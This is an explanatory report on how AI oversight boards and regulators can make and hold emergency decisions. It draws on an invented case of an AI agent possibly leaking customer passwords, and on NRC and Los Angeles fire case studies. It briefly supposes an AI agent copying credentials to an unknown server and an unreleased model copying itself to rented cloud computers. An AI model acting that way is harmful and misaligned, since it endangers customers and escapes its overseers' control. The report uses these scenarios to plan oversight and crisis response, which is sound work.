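# How AI oversight bodies can make and hold decisions in fast-moving crises

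## What an oversight body must do in a crisis, and the tools it has

An AI oversight body is a board, committee, regulator or task force with formal power to stop, restrict or permit what an AI developer does. Some are part of the companies that build AI systems, and others are part of governments. Most of their work is slow. Members read reports, question managers and approve plans at meetings scheduled months ahead. Boards of S&P 500 companies, which are large US firms, meet 7.1 times a year on average, according to the executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025). In a crisis, members must act much faster, because an AI system already in use can do more damage every hour.

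Suppose an AI developer sells an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer without a person approving each step, and several thousand firms use it to maintain their software. At four o'clock on a Friday, an engineer tells the developer's board that the agent may have been copying customers' passwords to a server that nobody at the company recognises. The logs are incomplete, and the cause may be a real attack or a harmless test that someone forgot to switch off. A proper investigation will take about three days, the next board meeting is three weeks away, and two directors are on planes.

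### Deciding too late, and giving way

The board may decide too late, or never decide. Psychologists call this decision inertia. *Avoidant authority* (Shortland, McCusker and colleagues, 2023) lists several forms of it: people avoid the choice, go over the same options again for no gain, or choose and then fail to carry the choice out. The study gave 234 US Army soldiers eight scenarios in which every option might do harm, and put them in the role of battalion commander in some and the more junior company commander in others. The soldiers found the decisions somewhat harder in the senior role. The paper also concludes that power makes people more likely to choose the option that avoids action, but the evidence for that is weaker. The assigned rank had no reliable effect on the choice. There was a small link between the choice and how powerful the soldiers said they felt, which appeared in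 the military scenarios. Each soldier also decided alone, whereas a board has to reach a vote.

*Group processes and interoperability*, a study of the UK's emergency response to Covid-19, draws on a review that found four pressures on commanders: lack of time, too much or too little information, uncertainty, and fear of blame. The Friday board faces all of them. *Operational enablers and barriers in hospital incident command* describes a partial remedy from staff at a university hospital who talked through an invented crisis. They kept fact-gathering separate from decision-making and accepted "80% decisions", made with enough information to act on but not all of it. This is one hospital's account of what helped, and nobody measured the effect.

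A body can also fail by deciding in time and then giving way to pressure. Suppose the board suspends the agent on Friday evening, and by Saturday the largest customers are threatening to leave and investors are calling directors. If the board restores the agent on Sunday under this pressure, having learned nothing new about the passwords, it has failed, even if the agent later proves safe. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Commercial pressure to keep pace with rivals tends to defeat voluntary restraint when nobody verifies or enforces it, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). A body that stalls needs someone with the power to act at once, while one that gives way needs something that slows reversal.

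Holding a decision means keeping to it under pressure, and changing it only through a stated procedure and for stated reasons. If investigators trace the server to a forgotten test, and the directors then meet, vote to lift the suspension and record why, they have held their decision in this sense. US administrative law has a comparable rule. In *FCC v. Fox*, a 2009 case about indecent language on television, the Supreme Court allowed an agency to reverse its policy if it acknowledges the change, has good reasons for it and stays within its statute. The agency need not prove that the new reasons are better than the old ones.

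That is a low bar for a crisis, since a body that has bent to pressure can usually write good reasons afterwards. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety policy shows how hard such reasons are to judge. The company published the new version, which makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that others can verify, but Mengesha and colleagues still cite the revision as evidence of commercial pressure. A body can make its own case easier to judge by stating, when it first decides, what evidence would change its decision.

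### Who can order what

A company's own board can act fastest, because it needs no new law to tell managers to stop. It can suspend a product, pause the training of a model or dismiss the chief executive. Some boards give safety questions to a committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. That committee can halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, under terms that Delaware's official news service published when the company restructured (Delaware News, 2025). Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff for this oversight.

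A regulator has authority over every company in its field. It can usually demand documents, order changes, impose fines or ban a product, but only on the grounds listed in its statute, and companies can challenge its orders in court. Italy's data protection authority, for example, had to rely on privacy law when it acted against ChatGPT in 2023.

Ministers and heads of government can act across fields if a law gives them the power. The US government issued an order against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has proposed including emergency powers in an AI bill. According to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, these powers would let the government obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models during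 a crisis.

An inter-agency task force brings together departments that each handle part of the problem, such as cyber defence and public health. It often cannot issue orders itself and relies on its members' powers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a working group of this kind, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. The group would handle coordination, contingency planning and reports to Congress, so an order to halt a system would still have to come from another body.

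With so many possible actors, each may wait for another to act. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a test that any government can run before a crisis. Officials consider a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, then work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power that agency would need to stop it. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance.

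### The tools

A playbook is a written plan the body agrees in advance, setting out who does what if a given event occurs. The trigger is the observable fact that puts the plan into action. In the invented case, the playbook might require the head of security to ring the chair of the board within an hour of finding customers' passwords on an unknown server. Some AI developers publish "if-then commitments" on this principle, naming a dangerous capability and the safety measures they will take if a model reaches it. Governments have fewer such plans. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (February 2026) described China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. China's emergency law covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes adding capability tests,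 thresholds and ready-made safeguards to the phases before an emergency begins.

Playbooks can prepare people for the wrong event. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans made no allowance for people who spread Covid-19 without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore prefer to ask which government capabilities would help in many different crises. In a pilot, they rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list and judged that governments could not improvise 12 of those 13 in time. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings per capability, so the figure is a rough guide.

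Lawmakers can also set a trigger too late. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, treats the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also mostly requires harm to have occurred. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm appears when severe and irreversible harm is likely, there is little time to intervene, and no single actor can see both the cause and the damage. The password case plausibly meets all three conditions.

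Somebody must be able to act on the trigger while directors are travelling. Delegated authority is power that a body has given in advance to one member or official to act in its name. The developer's board might let its chair suspend any product for up to 72 hours. The wording needs care, because most bodies have a quorum, the smallest number of members who can lawfully act. The US National Labor Relations Board, which has five seats and rules on disputes between employers and workers, delegated its powers to three members at the end of 2007. One of them then left, and the remaining two decided cases for 27 months. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they had no authority to do this, as JURIST's *Supreme Court rules NLRB must have 3 member panel to exercise authority* (2010) reported. The ruling invalidated almost 600 decisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Process Steel*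 (2010), a law firm's note to clients. A company that wanted to resist a halt would look for this kind of flaw.

The order the chair signs at six o'clock on Friday should be an interim measure, a temporary order that keeps the situation stable while people gather facts. It might cut off the agent's access to customers' systems and require staff to preserve the logs, without deciding who was at fault or whether the product has a future. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends that governments hold crisis powers, including rapid requests for data and temporary restrictions on operations, with pre-defined triggers. It also calls for courts and strict transparency rules to keep these powers in check.

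Ratification is the full body's later vote to confirm, change or cancel what its delegate did. The directors might meet by video on Sunday evening and confirm the suspension for all customers, or lift it for those whose systems hold no passwords. A vote to confirm gives the whole board's authority to an order that one person signed. The meeting also lets directors who disagree object formally, which may make them less likely to take their objections to journalists.

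Two of the tools concern time. An expiry date ends an emergency measure unless the body renews it, so the chair's 72-hour order would lapse at six on Monday evening. A cooling-off period instead prevents anyone from taking or reversing a given step for a fixed time. If the playbook forbids the board to restore the agent within 48 hours of suspending it, a director who takes an angry call on Saturday can truthfully say that nothing can change before Sunday evening. The drawback is that the agent would stay suspended even if the investigators cleared it on Saturday morning. The playbook could allow an exception when they put such a finding in writing, but customers and investors would then press the investigators instead of the directors.

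A communication protocol is a set of rules, agreed in advance, on who tells whom what, in what order and how soon. In the password case, the chair might tell the regulator on Friday night and the customers an hour later, with one named person answering the press. Chatham House notes that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and governments cannot coordinate a response to a threat they don't know about. It also found that people built their response networks during the emergency instead of beforehand in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the Covid-19 pandemic.

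After a crisis, the body can hold an after-action review, a structured study of what it planned, what happened and why the two differed. The developer might discover, for example, that the playbook listed an old telephone number for the chair. International aviation rules require investigators to study near misses without assigning blame, and Gomez and colleagues count this among the precedents for AI. A tabletop exercise, in which decision-makers talk through an invented crisis, can expose the same faults before a real one. CNAS recommends regular exercises that include both AI companies and officials. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes a criterion for whether emergency exercises with AI scenarios have taken place since 2024, though it is much harder to establish whether anyone learned from them.

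### Whether to halt before the facts are in

The chair still has to choose, on Friday evening, between suspending the agent at once and leaving it running for the three days that the investigation will take. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm per day if it is real and the agent keeps running, and C the cost per day of suspending an agent that is in fact safe. Waiting then costs pH a day on average, and halting costs (1 − p)C. Halting first is better when

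pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

Suppose H is $20 million a day and C is $2 million a day. The threshold is 2/22, or about 9%. If the engineers put the probability at 20%, waiting three days has an expected harm of 0.2 × 20 × 3 = $12 million, compared with 0.8 × 2 × 3 = $4.8 million for suspending for three days, so the chair should suspend. At 5%, the expected harm is $3 million for waiting and $5.7 million for suspending, so the chair should wait.

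Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. According to *The threshold model revisited*, Pauker and Kassirer developed the classic model for this decision. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold, the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat, as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). If a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm, the threshold is 10%.

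An expiry date caps the cost of a mistake. If the agent is safe, the 72-hour order wastes at most $6 million, while an open-ended order that lasts sixty days because nobody wants to sign the release wastes $120 million. The date also forces someone to redo the calculation with better information. If the investigators have brought the probability down to 3% by Monday evening, another day of suspension costs $1.94 million on average and prevents $0.6 million of harm, so the order should lapse. But if the threat is real and the board cannot raise a quorum on Monday, the order lapses anyway and the agent goes back to doing $20 million of damage a day. Letting the chair renew the order once would reduce that risk but raise the cap.

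The formula leaves out irreversible harm. Suppose thieves would use the passwords during those three days to copy medical records, causing a one-time loss of $500 million that no later halt could reverse. The threshold for a three-day suspension drops to 6/(6 + 60 + 500), about 1%, and the chair should suspend even at 5%. A needless halt can also damage the board's credibility, making customers and courts take its next order less seriously. If the board values that loss at $30 million, the threshold without the medical records rises to 36/(36 + 60), or 37.5%. With both losses included, it is about 6%. Nobody can estimate either loss with much confidence, yet they change the threshold more than the daily costs do. The formula should also count the credibility a body loses by waiting while people are harmed.

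People also depart from the formula when they know it. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, invented cases of lung clots and leukaemia, and told them the probability above which treatment was justified. More of them treated as the threshold fell, as the theory predicts. But a model that combined the calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than the calculation alone. The sample was small and the patients were fictional. Still, the chair on Friday evening will find it much easier to picture customers complaining about a needless halt than the people whose passwords are leaking. If the board has already settled H, C and the threshold in its playbook, the chair only has to estimate p.

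## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants in the United States. Five commissioners, including a chairman, lead it and settle policy by majority vote. In 1979 the law did not allow them to hand their emergency powers to a single member. After the accident at Three Mile Island that March, President Carter and Congress put the chairman in sole charge of emergencies. Gregory Jaczko, the chairman in 2011, used that authority after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the other commissioners disputed how he had used it.

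### Three Mile Island: the first two days

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and the fuel overheated.

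The fullest account of what followed is the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission. NRC staff reached the plant within hours, but the agency took about two days to grasp how serious the damage was. On Wednesday afternoon, hydrogen exploded inside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Plant staff thought the thud was a ventilation damper slamming and the jump in pressure was an instrument fault, and NRC headquarters did not learn of the explosion until Friday. On Thursday afternoon, an NRC official told reporters that the danger to people off the island was over. That evening, a test of the reactor's water showed far more damage than he had expected, and at ten o'clock a colleague called the governor's office to say that a release of radiation was now more likely.

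On Thursday, tanks of slightly radioactive waste water were close to overflowing. Two NRC officials told Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, that they had no objection to emptying the tanks into the river, because the radiation was within NRC limits. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, did not know where the water came from and ordered the company to stop. By then it had released about 40,000 gallons. Neither the NRC officials at the plant nor the governor's aides wanted to be the ones to authorise the rest, and they spent hours agreeing the wording of a press release. The delay did not make the water any safer, and the company resumed the discharge shortly after midnight.

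### The evacuation advice of Friday 30 March

At ten past seven on Friday morning, a plant supervisor began moving radioactive gas from one tank to another, knowing that leaks would let some of it into the air. A helicopter 130 feet above the plant's vent stack measured 1,200 millirems an hour. An American receives a few hundred millirems a year from natural and medical sources.

At NRC headquarters in Bethesda, Maryland, senior staff had heard a false report that the waste gas tanks were full, which would have forced their relief valves open. They asked Lake Barrett, a section leader, what dose this would give people outside the plant. He quickly calculated 1,200 millirems an hour at ground level. Within 10 or 15 seconds, someone in the room announced that Three Mile Island had reported a reading of 1,200.

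The officials treated the match as confirmation. Nobody checked whether the reading was taken on the ground or in the air, whether it was taken inside the plant's boundary, or what had caused it. Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, told a colleague to advise Pennsylvania to evacuate. The colleague apparently chose the distance of ten miles downwind himself. This advice came from the staff, not the five commissioners.

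The NRC's advice to evacuate spread quickly. At 9:25 the state's emergency director told Dauphin County, which surrounds Harrisburg, to expect an evacuation order in five minutes, and the county warned listeners on local radio. The head of the state's radiation bureau thought an evacuation unnecessary. He couldn't reach the governor by telephone, so he went to the governor's office to argue against it. An NRC inspector at the plant learned of his own agency's advice from an angry company employee whose wife had heard it, and he began calling his superiors to get the advice withdrawn.

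Shortly after ten, Hendrie told Governor Richard Thornburgh that no evacuation was needed. He suggested that people within five miles downwind stay indoors for half an hour, and Thornburgh extended the advice to everyone within ten miles. At about 11:40 Hendrie called again and apologised for his staff's mistake. An aide to the state's health secretary had just proposed moving pregnant women and very young children, and Thornburgh asked Hendrie about it. According to the head of the radiation bureau, Hendrie replied that if his own wife were pregnant and he had small children in the area, he would get them out. Soon after half past twelve, Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. By then, people near the plant had heard that an evacuation was coming, that none was needed, that they should stay indoors, and that some of them should leave.

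Governor Thornburgh had to decide between advisers who were answering different questions. His radiation bureau saw no reason for any protective action because the radiation measured outside the plant was low. Hendrie was worried about what the reactor might release next. Thornburgh also knew that evacuation could kill people. He later told the Kemeny Commission that he had thought about patients in intensive care, babies in incubators and ordinary traffic accidents. The NRC had required a plan for only the two miles around the plant, and the counties had plans for five, an area with about 25,000 residents. By late Friday night the state was asking for plans out to 20 miles, an area with 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison.

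### One voice at the plant, five in Washington

Thornburgh asked Hendrie to send him one expert he could rely on. President Carter sent Denton and had a special telephone link set up between the plant, the governor, the White House and the NRC. Denton had initiated the mistaken evacuation advice that morning from Bethesda, but at the plant he could question engineers directly. The Kemeny Commission found that communications improved only after he arrived.

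On the third day of the accident, the White House and the governor then agreed on a communication protocol under which Denton would speak about the condition of the plant, the governor's office about evacuation, and the White House about federal relief. This reduced the confusion but left gaps. Nobody was responsible for publishing radiation readings from outside the plant. From Saturday, the state's emergency director no longer attended the governor's briefings, so county officials had to rely on the news. By Saturday night a state senator was warning that Dauphin County would order its own evacuation at nine the next morning unless it got better information. The lieutenant governor went to see the county's officials, and the county did not carry out the threat.

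The commissioners had meanwhile taken over advising Thornburgh but had no procedure for weighing what their staff told them. The Kemeny Commission found them absorbed in the details of evacuation planning and in drafting a press release. On Friday Hendrie told colleagues that he and the governor were like two blind men staggering around making decisions. An NRC transcript (1979) shows that all five commissioners were in his office at 10:27 on Saturday morning.

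By then NRC staff were worrying about a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor, which had formed when hot steam reacted with the metal casing of the fuel. Radiation also splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and they feared that enough oxygen would build up for the bubble to explode. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, had told the NRC on Thursday night that there was no excess oxygen, but Roger Mattson, the NRC official leading the work in Bethesda, said he never got the message. On Saturday afternoon Hendrie told reporters that people up to 10 or 20 miles away might have to leave if engineers tried to force the bubble out. That evening the Associated Press reported that some NRC officials feared an explosion within days. Denton, standing beside Thornburgh in Harrisburg, told reporters that there was no near-term danger at all.

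On Sunday Mattson met Hendrie and two other commissioners. They agreed that the bubble already contained about 5% oxygen, enough for the hydrogen to burn. Hendrie and Mattson then drove to Pennsylvania and met Denton and his deputy, Victor Stello, in an airport hangar minutes before President Carter landed. Stello told Mattson that he was wrong, because reactors of this type normally run with extra hydrogen in their cooling water, which combines with any free oxygen to form water. Denton had to brief the President while his two experts still disagreed. By three o'clock, after telephone calls to outside laboratories and companies, Mattson accepted that the bubble would not explode.

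Shortly before four, three of the other four commissioners met without Hendrie and discussed the conflicting estimates. One of them, Richard Kennedy, phoned Hendrie to say that Thornburgh should advise people within two miles to leave, unless the experts at the plant had better information. Hendrie told him that they did. A majority of the five commissioners had been ready to recommend an evacuation because of a danger that the experts at the plant had already ruled out, and only the condition they attached kept that advice from reaching the governor.

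On Sunday the NRC told neither the public nor Thornburgh that it had miscalculated. On Monday Denton called the earlier estimates too conservative, without admitting that they were wrong. Mattson later testified that officials had wanted to "save some wiggle room in order to preserve credibility". They had changed their judgement for good reasons, but because they obscured both the change and the reasons, the public could not tell whether they were correcting an error or backing down.

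Very little radiation escaped. One projection was a total of 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the roughly two million people within 50 miles. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the main harm to health was severe but short-lived mental stress, and that NRC officials had added to people's anxiety between Friday and Sunday.

### A single administrator, or a stronger chairman

The Kemeny Commission doubted that five commissioners deciding together were suited to managing an emergency, or to running the agency at all. It recommended replacing them with a single administrator from outside the NRC, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. The administrator's term would not coincide with the President's, but the President could dismiss the administrator at any time. A separate committee of up to 15 members, including at least one state governor, would oversee the new agency and report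 every year to the President and Congress.

The events of March 1979 support only part of this proposal. Friday's false alarm came from senior staff who skipped a basic check, and a single administrator in Bethesda would have received the same wrong number from the same people. The case against the five commissioners is stronger for the weekend, when their chairman was in Pennsylvania and three of them were drafting advice from older information. But the Kemeny Commission also based its proposal on the agency's ordinary work, where it found that the commissioners had cut themselves off from plant licensing and were unclear about their role.

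Carter kept the five-member Commission. The White House's *Message of the President* told Congress that the full Commission could not deal quickly with emergencies or speak with one clear voice, and that the law prevented it from delegating its emergency authority to a member. Its *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) addressed these problems by giving the chairman almost all responsibilities except policy, formal rules, and most orders and rulings on individual cases, which stayed with the full Commission. The chairman also became the NRC's official spokesman. If it was unclear whether a matter belonged to the full Commission, the commissioners could decide by majority vote.

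Regardless of that division of work, Section 3 of the plan transfers to the chairman all the Commission's functions in an emergency "concerning a particular facility or materials licensed or regulated by the Commission". These include declaring an emergency, issuing orders, setting specific policies, and advising the public and the civil authorities. The chairman may delegate any of these functions to another commissioner or to the staff. Whoever acts must follow the Commission's policy guidelines, inform the other commissioners "to the maximum extent possible under the emergency conditions", and give the Commission a complete and timely report after the emergency.

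In the terms of the invented password case, this is delegated authority with a report afterwards but no ratification and no expiry date. The other commissioners can shape an emergency decision only by writing guidelines beforehand. The plan does not define an emergency, require the chairman to announce that one has begun, or say who decides that it has ended. Any NRC employee may go directly to a commissioner about a critical safety problem that the agency is not properly addressing, which gives staff a way round an uncommunicative chairman.

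The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, thought a commission was better than a single head for deciding nuclear policy, and wanted a stronger chairman to run daily work. But its review of the plan, *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, also recorded that individual commissioners were worried about their access to information and their ability to hold the chairman accountable. On 30 May 1980 the House rejected a resolution to block the plan, which took effect later that year.

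### Fukushima, March 2011

The earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on 11 March 2011, and the NRC began staffing its operations centre around the clock. On 16 March the agency advised Americans within 50 miles of Fukushima Daiichi to leave. Japan had ordered people within 20 kilometres, about 12 miles, to evacuate and told those between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. The NRC's recommended distance was about five times the ten-mile radius for which American nuclear plants plan evacuations.

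The advice rested partly on a belief that the pool holding used fuel at Unit 4, one of the plant's six reactors, had lost its water. Unit 4 had been shut for maintenance, and workers had moved all the fuel from its reactor into the pool, where it still needed constant cooling. On 15 March an explosion wrecked the building. With no fuel in the reactor, the obvious source of hydrogen for the explosion was fuel overheating in a pool that had boiled or leaked dry. Jaczko told a House hearing on 16 March that the pool had no water left, which Japanese officials disputed almost immediately. The NRC also used computer projections of the radiation doses that hypothetical large releases would cause.

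The pool had not run dry. Later inspections and water samples showed that the fuel was largely undamaged, and investigators traced the hydrogen to Unit 3, which shared ventilation pipes with Unit 4. This outcome was partly luck. The US National Academies concluded in 2016 that water had leaked into the pool from the flooded space above the reactor next to it, and that the fuel might otherwise have been exposed.

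Jaczko was therefore wrong about the fact, but his decision was easier to defend than Friday's advice at Three Mile Island. Relatively few Americans lived within 50 miles of Fukushima, so asking them to leave was much less disruptive than evacuating the Japanese residents of the same area, and a large release would have harmed those Americans irreversibly. By the reasoning in the password case, a modest probability would have been enough to justify the advice. The advice stayed in place for months after the belief about the pool had proved wrong. It had no expiry date or scheduled review, so nobody had to explain whether the remaining dangers still justified 50 miles.

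### Were the emergency powers in use?

Section 3 refers to facilities and materials that the Commission licenses or regulates, and the NRC did not license Fukushima Daiichi. The other four commissioners, two from each party, complained to the White House in October 2011 about Jaczko's conduct as chairman, and Congress took up the dispute over his emergency authority that December. Ed Markey's office (2011), which had once employed Jaczko, published a report arguing that he had kept his colleagues fully informed. The report quoted NRC guidance giving the chairman "sole discretion to determine when to declare an emergency". It also cited the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the NRC's chairman had apparently used the powers to direct the agency's early response. The House Oversight Committee (2011) published an opposing report, which argued in part that the agency's structure depended on five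 commissioners because Congress and the White House had rejected the single-administrator model in 1980.

In June 2012 the NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, who investigates misconduct inside the agency, reported on the charges against Chairman Jaczko. They included exceeding the chairman's authority, failing to keep the other commissioners fully informed, and failing to give them a timely report afterwards (Dalton, 2012, *Jaczko did not exceed authority on Fukushima accident, report concludes*). Bell cleared Jaczko of the main charge. He found that Jaczko's use of emergency powers was consistent with the precedent of 2001 and that nothing required the chairman to make a formal declaration (World Nuclear News, *Jaczko probe concludes*). He also found that Jaczko had made "reasonable efforts" to tell colleagues about important actions during the crisis (Associated Press, 2012).

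Other findings were less favourable to Jaczko. According to Atomic Insights' *Why was Jaczko asked to resign?*, a post on a blog critical of him, Bell also concluded that Jaczko's use of the powers did not match the wording of section 3 and relied on a debatable reading by the NRC's General Counsel. This is compatible with the other accounts, since an official can follow doubtful legal advice without acting improperly. ExchangeMonitor's *Long-Awaited NRC IG Report Gets Mixed Reception on Capitol Hill* (2014) adds that Bell found Jaczko had at other times read his authority broadly and tried to control what information reached the Commission. Bell also counted at least 15 occasions on which senior staff or commissioners had found Jaczko intimidating. Lawmakers reacted largely along party lines. Jaczko, who had already announced his resignation, responded in *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory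 B. Jaczko* that the report contained nothing new of substance.

Whoever was right about the law, the lack of a declaration did practical damage because the other commissioners could not be sure when Jaczko was acting as the NRC's emergency decision-maker and when he was acting as an ordinary chairman, who needs their votes on policy. Jimmy Carter told the Inspector General's office that the plan, which his administration had written, gave the chairman special authority but not extraordinary powers, according to Atomic Insights' *President Carter's opinion of whether Jaczko exceeded authorities granted by Reorganization Act*. Carter also said that a chairman should pass staff recommendations to the other commissioners unaltered and state any disagreement separately.

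Congress dealt with part of the problem in December 2014. Under section 5854 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, a chairman who begins to use the emergency powers must notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within one day and explain why the circumstances justify it. The chairman must then report to the committees at least once a week and tell them within a day of giving up the powers. These notices show when the use of emergency powers starts and ends, but the law still leaves unclear whether an accident abroad qualifies, and it gives the other commissioners no vote on whether the emergency should continue.

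### One decider or a group

The usual argument for a single decider is speed, because a chairman can answer a governor in minutes, while five commissioners must be found, briefed and brought to a vote. But the NRC made its worst mistake at Three Mile Island quickly. A vote on Friday morning might have delayed the evacuation advice long enough for someone at the plant to explain the helicopter reading. If the danger had been real, the vote might equally have delayed the advice by an hour when people downwind needed to leave. A better safeguard would have been a rule that nobody sends advice outside the agency until someone at the site has confirmed where a measurement came from. Either a chairman or a full commission could follow that rule with one telephone call.

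Supporters of a single decider also want the public to hear one account. Denton's arrival at Three Mile Island is good evidence that this helps, but he was neither a commissioner nor the head of the agency, and the NRC could have named a spokesman while keeping its decisions with all five members. Denton was useful to Thornburgh because he was at the plant and could question the engineers. In 2011, Jaczko had undisputed authority to speak for the NRC, and he confidently announced that a pool was empty when it was not.

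The main argument for a group is that somebody in it may notice a mistake. Stello did this in the hangar, and without him the hydrogen scare would probably have lasted longer. But Stello understood the reactor's chemistry and had been at the plant since Friday. The commissioners in Bethesda all relied on the same staff, so having more of them added votes but hardly any knowledge. The other four commissioners in 2011 were in a similar position, since they too depended mainly on NRC staff for news of the pool. A group can catch an error only if somebody in it has different information or is willing to argue, so the complaint that Jaczko controlled information matters more than the complaint that he acted alone. A chairman who decides what the other commissioners may read makes them less likely to notice his mistakes.

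A group can also resist pressure better. The single administrator the Kemeny Commission proposed would have served at the President's pleasure, so a President who disliked an order to close a plant could have replaced the person who signed it. Five commissioners with fixed, staggered terms are harder to replace. The argument for a single administrator is that five people can easily avoid responsibility they share, while the public can see whom to blame when one person decides. But Jaczko's colleagues knew whom to blame and had no formal way to act on it. They went to the White House, Congress and the Inspector General, and got no answer until 15 months after the earthquake, too late to affect the NRC's response to Fukushima.

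In Italy, the president of the data protection authority can take urgent measures alone, but the authority's board must then confirm them. A similar rule at the NRC would have let Jaczko issue the 50-mile advice on 16 March and required the commissioners to decide that same week whether section 3 covered a plant in Japan. To keep a divided board from overturning a sound evacuation while buses were on the road, the rule could leave the chairman's order in force unless a majority votes to replace it and gives written reasons. A tired or frightened majority could still make the wrong change. On Sunday 1 April 1979, three commissioners were ready to recommend an evacuation that nobody needed, and they held back only because they had first asked what the people at the plant knew.

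## The Los Angeles fires of January 2025, and tests of plans, drills and reviews

Two wildfires broke out in Los Angeles County, California, on 7 January 2025, during a windstorm that forecasters had warned about for a week. The Palisades fire started near the coast in the morning. The Eaton fire started at about 6:15 p.m. in a canyon above Altadena, a foothill community north of the city. Together they killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures, according to the *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which the consulting firm McChrystal Group wrote for the county's elected supervisors.

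Nineteen of the 31 victims died in the Eaton fire. Castleman, Ellis and Toohey reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that all but one of the 19 were found in west Altadena. The county sent that area its first evacuation alert at 3:25 the next morning, nine hours after the fire started. Los Angeles was better equipped than the NRC had been in 1979, with evacuation zones drawn in advance, software to alert the phones in each zone, and a command system that American fire services had used for decades.

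### Who could decide and who could send

The Unified Command was responsible for evacuation decisions. It consisted of senior officers from the county fire department, the sheriff's department, the city of Pasadena and the Angeles National Forest. They worked from a command post that moved to the Rose Bowl stadium that evening. They could issue a warning, which let residents choose whether to leave, or a mandatory order.

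The Unified Command relied on the county's Office of Emergency Management to send alerts to phones, which it could not do itself. Once the officers had picked the zones, a member of the Office's staff at the command post phoned or texted a colleague in the county's operations centre, who entered the zones in the software and sent the message. These steps took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with 30 to 60 under the old system, according to an Associated Press article in Insurance Journal (2025). Only four people were trained in the software, which the county had contracted for in November.

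Los Angeles County had workable rules for sending an alert, but its rules for deciding on an evacuation were outdated, unclear and contradictory about who held which authority, according to the county's summary of McChrystal Group's findings (Los Angeles County, 2025). The county also had no trigger to widen the alerts automatically. Commanders sometimes warned neighbouring zones when they ordered one zone to leave, but no policy required them to.

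### The night in west Altadena

*Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), which the consulting firm Citygate Associates wrote for the county fire department, is the most detailed account of the decisions. Citygate interviewed 14 people and checked their memories against dispatch logs, phone records and satellite images. According to the report, the commanders were looking east because a 1993 fire in the same mountains had burned mainly eastwards and the Eaton fire began the same way. Lake Avenue, a long north-south street through Altadena, became the western edge of the early alerts. The county sent a first advisory to 12 zones at 6:48 p.m., ordered seven zones to evacuate at 7:26, and at nine ordered out two more, immediately east of Lake Avenue. The commanders thought this left a wide margin of safety.

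High winds had grounded the aircraft early in the evening, so nobody at the command post could see the fire spreading west across the dark mountainside. But a timeline by the Fire Safety Research Institute, which investigated for the state's governor, lists several radio calls between about 10:20 and 11:20 p.m. reporting fire moving west towards Lake Avenue, according to a newspaper article on Magzter. At 10:30 the fire department sent the incident commander to a new fire elsewhere in the county, and another management team took over. At 11:49 a battalion chief reported a building on fire west of Lake Avenue, and at 12:55 a deputy sheriff reported a burning house there.

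Around midnight, a security supervisor from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre nearby, came to the command post to warn that a fire in any of four buildings could be catastrophic. The warning took up much of the commanders' attention for about two hours. Between 1 and 2 a.m., the officer directing crews in the field received a request every two minutes, on average, to deal with another burning building.

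At 2:18 a.m. a crew reported by radio that they could see the fire moving west along the foothills. The commanders took about 42 minutes to choose which zones to evacuate, and passed their list to the Office of Emergency Management at about three. The office sent the alert about 25 minutes later, at 3:25, ordering 13 zones west of Lake Avenue to leave. Faster software could have shortened only the second of these delays, and each was much shorter than the two and a half hours between the battalion chief's report and the 2:18 radio call.

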